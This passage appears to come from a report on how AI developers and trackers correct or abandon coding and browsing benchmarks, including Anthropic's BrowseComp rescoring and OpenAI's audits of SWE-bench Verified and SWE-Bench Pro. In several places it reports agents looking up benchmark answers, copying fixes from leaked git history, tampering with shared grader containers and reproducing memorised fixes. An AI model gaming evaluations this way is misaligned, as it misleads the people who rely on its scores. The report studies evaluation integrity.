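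|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | Marked all 3 incorrect | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, multiple agents | 11 | Re-ran them; 8 were still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | Marked all 9 incorrect | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, multiple agents | 11 | Re-ran them; 5 were still correct | 82.62% | 82.07% |

For the multi-agent runs, Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and tried the questions again. The two models then answered 13 of the 22 questions (59%) correctly. Marking the single-agent answers incorrect was therefore probably a little harsh, since the models might have found some of them without the leaked sources. It also meant that Anthropic treated the two set-ups differently, though the effect is small here. Marking all 11 of Opus 4.6's multi-agent cases incorrect would have lowered its score from 86.57% to 85.94%.

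The change log is detailed enough for readers to check the four corrections, and three of them match. The exception is Sonnet 4.6's multi-agent score. Losing 6 correct answers should have lowered it to 82.15%, but the published 82.07% implies a loss of 7. Either another answer also changed, or one of the numbers is slightly wrong.

Anthropic also says that it rechecked only the best single-agent set-up for each model. The other points on the Opus 4.6 card's chart of scores at several token limits may therefore still include some unintended solutions. Without this disclosure, a reader might assume that the correction covered the whole chart.

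The change log is less clear about what the agents did. It includes no explanation of "unintended solutions", but it links to a post about evaluation awareness on BrowseComp. The cases may therefore include the behaviour Abdelnabi and colleagues describe, in which agents recognised the test and looked for the benchmark. A sentence about the kind of access would have helped other evaluators decide whether to check their own runs.

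Anthropic had made a similar correction on 17 February, when it found three more cases of cheating on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. The score with tools fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. For that benchmark, Anthropic also published the list of sites it blocked. Other evaluators can block the same sites, though people can use the list to find answers.

### OpenAI stops using SWE-bench Verified

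Anthropic could correct its scores because it had found only a few affected answers. Sometimes the problem is too widespread to correct this way, or a repair can't remove it. Wang and colleagues found that patches often failed when an agent and its grader shared a container, because the agent could still interfere with whatever the grader relied on. Such a benchmark needs a new design. Models that learned the answers in training are an even harder problem, because changing the containers doesn't remove the answers from the models.

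OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this kind of contamination as one of two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. The announcement, dated 23 February, says OpenAI has stopped reporting Verified scores and recommends that other developers do the same. The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

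OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problems they found. The reviewers judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) seriously flawed. In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, although the issue report never mentioned that name. In another 26, the tests checked for features outside the issue, and the other 7 had various faults.

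The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the overall share of flawed tasks would be 82 of 500, or 16.4%. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit those tasks. If all 82 were impossible, no model could legitimately score more than 83.6%, which is only 2.7 points above the best score at the time.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue report didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. The 31 tasks accounted for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score. Memory may not explain all 31 solutions, but it could also have helped the model on ordinary tasks.

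To check for memorised answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the official fix. In the cases with the strongest signs of memorisation, a separate judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task and its fix after receiving only the task's ID.

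This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the benchmark. But OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model remembered, so it is impossible to calculate how much contamination raised their scores. The flawed tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so the published scores could be too high or too low.

A maintainer could repair or drop the 82 flawed tasks, but the contamination would remain. Suppose a model passed 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones. Dropping all 82 would raise its score from 80% to 88.3% (369 of 418), without showing how many of the 369 passes relied on memory. OpenAI's decision to stop using the benchmark for its leading models therefore seems reasonable.

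OpenAI helped create Verified, but the SWE-bench team maintains it, so OpenAI could stop supporting the benchmark and reporting its own scores on it but couldn't close the leaderboard. In June 2026, almost four months later, the SWE-bench team still described Verified on its page as a subset "for reliable evaluation" that it had created with OpenAI.

### OpenAI retracts its advice on SWE-Bench Pro

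OpenAI's February announcement recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same check for memorised answers had found fewer and milder cases on that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete official fix. But the check covered only what models remembered from training, not what agents could read while working on a task. SWE-Bench Pro's official containers still exposed later git history, which agents could exploit, and the announcement didn't mention this.

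OpenAI retracted the recommendation in July, after the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the company's estimate that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two separate ways. In the first, AI agents with access to each task's code examined it several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The remaining 445 tasks had only the automated check, so both counts could be too low.

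Three of the four main faults mostly make correct work fail: overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions. The fourth, tests that miss part of the requested change, can let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this fault as the main problem on 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. OpenAI's list of main faults doesn't include the leaked git history, although Poolside had published its findings two months earlier.

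The leak could help explain how models scored so high on a benchmark with so many faulty tasks. By the engineers' count, about 24.7% of the tasks were broken for reasons other than incomplete tests. If all of these tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 75.3%. The best model had scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them. It may have guessed an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, remembered the official fix, or copied the fix from the git history or the web. A better notice would have tried to separate these explanations, because they have different implications for old scores.

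OpenAI had an interest in both decisions because people compare its models with competitors' on these benchmarks. The retraction may have removed an unfavourable comparison. llm-stats lists a developer-reported score of 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, so the 80.3% probably belonged to another company's model. But OpenAI was also admitting to problems in a benchmark it had helped create and in its own recent advice. When Scale AI later repaired SWE-Bench Pro, it too found that a similar share of the tasks needed substantial changes. The finding is credible, then, even if the decision also suited OpenAI.

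In its retraction, OpenAI called for experienced software developers to write new coding benchmarks specifically to test models, but it didn't name another public one for developers to use. Not naming one was probably better than recommending a benchmark without a full audit, but it left outsiders with fewer shared results for comparing leading models. OpenAI could have reduced this problem by continuing to publish SWE-Bench Pro scores with a warning, or by reporting a second score that excluded the broken tasks.

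### Epoch AI's rating and the scores still in circulation

Epoch AI took a milder approach to SWE-bench Verified, rating it "Flawed" in September 2026 but keeping its page and results online. This preserves the record and lets visitors see the warning.

Epoch AI's description of the benchmark doesn't explain the rating, however. Its older error estimate of 5% to 10% comes to at most 50 tasks, but OpenAI had found 82 flawed tasks while checking only part of the set. The two groups may have used different standards, but an explanation next to the label would help readers. Epoch already closes the git-history leak in its runs, so the rating probably reflects faulty tasks or contamination.

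Warnings are less consistent elsewhere. Codesota, a site that collects benchmark scores, marks SWE-bench as "Superseded" and warns readers about scores on Verified, which it says still dominate developers' announcements. But it dates OpenAI's decision to September 2025, five months too early, and says that attention has moved to SWE-Bench Pro because it controls contamination better. A reader who followed this could easily switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had also abandoned. In July 2026, ForgeCode's website still carried its old claim to first place on Terminal-Bench, after the maintainers had set the scores for some of its attempts to zero.

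A model's old score can still be cited after the developer corrects it. In its review of IQuest-Coder-V1, aicybr gives both the original 81.4% and the corrected 76.2%, and warns that the model's benchmark results are self-reported.

Wang and colleagues, writing months later, mention only the 81.4%. They also say that the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the git history. That would be about 102 answers, but the correction removed only 26. They probably confused the share of attempts in which the model searched the history with the share of correct answers it copied.

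Developers can make this kind of mistake less likely by putting the correction beside the original score, as Anthropic did in its system cards. A separate post is easier to miss, and people who run sites that copy scores automatically may never see it. They also need to record the benchmark version and date of each run so they can tell which scores a maintainer's notice applies to.
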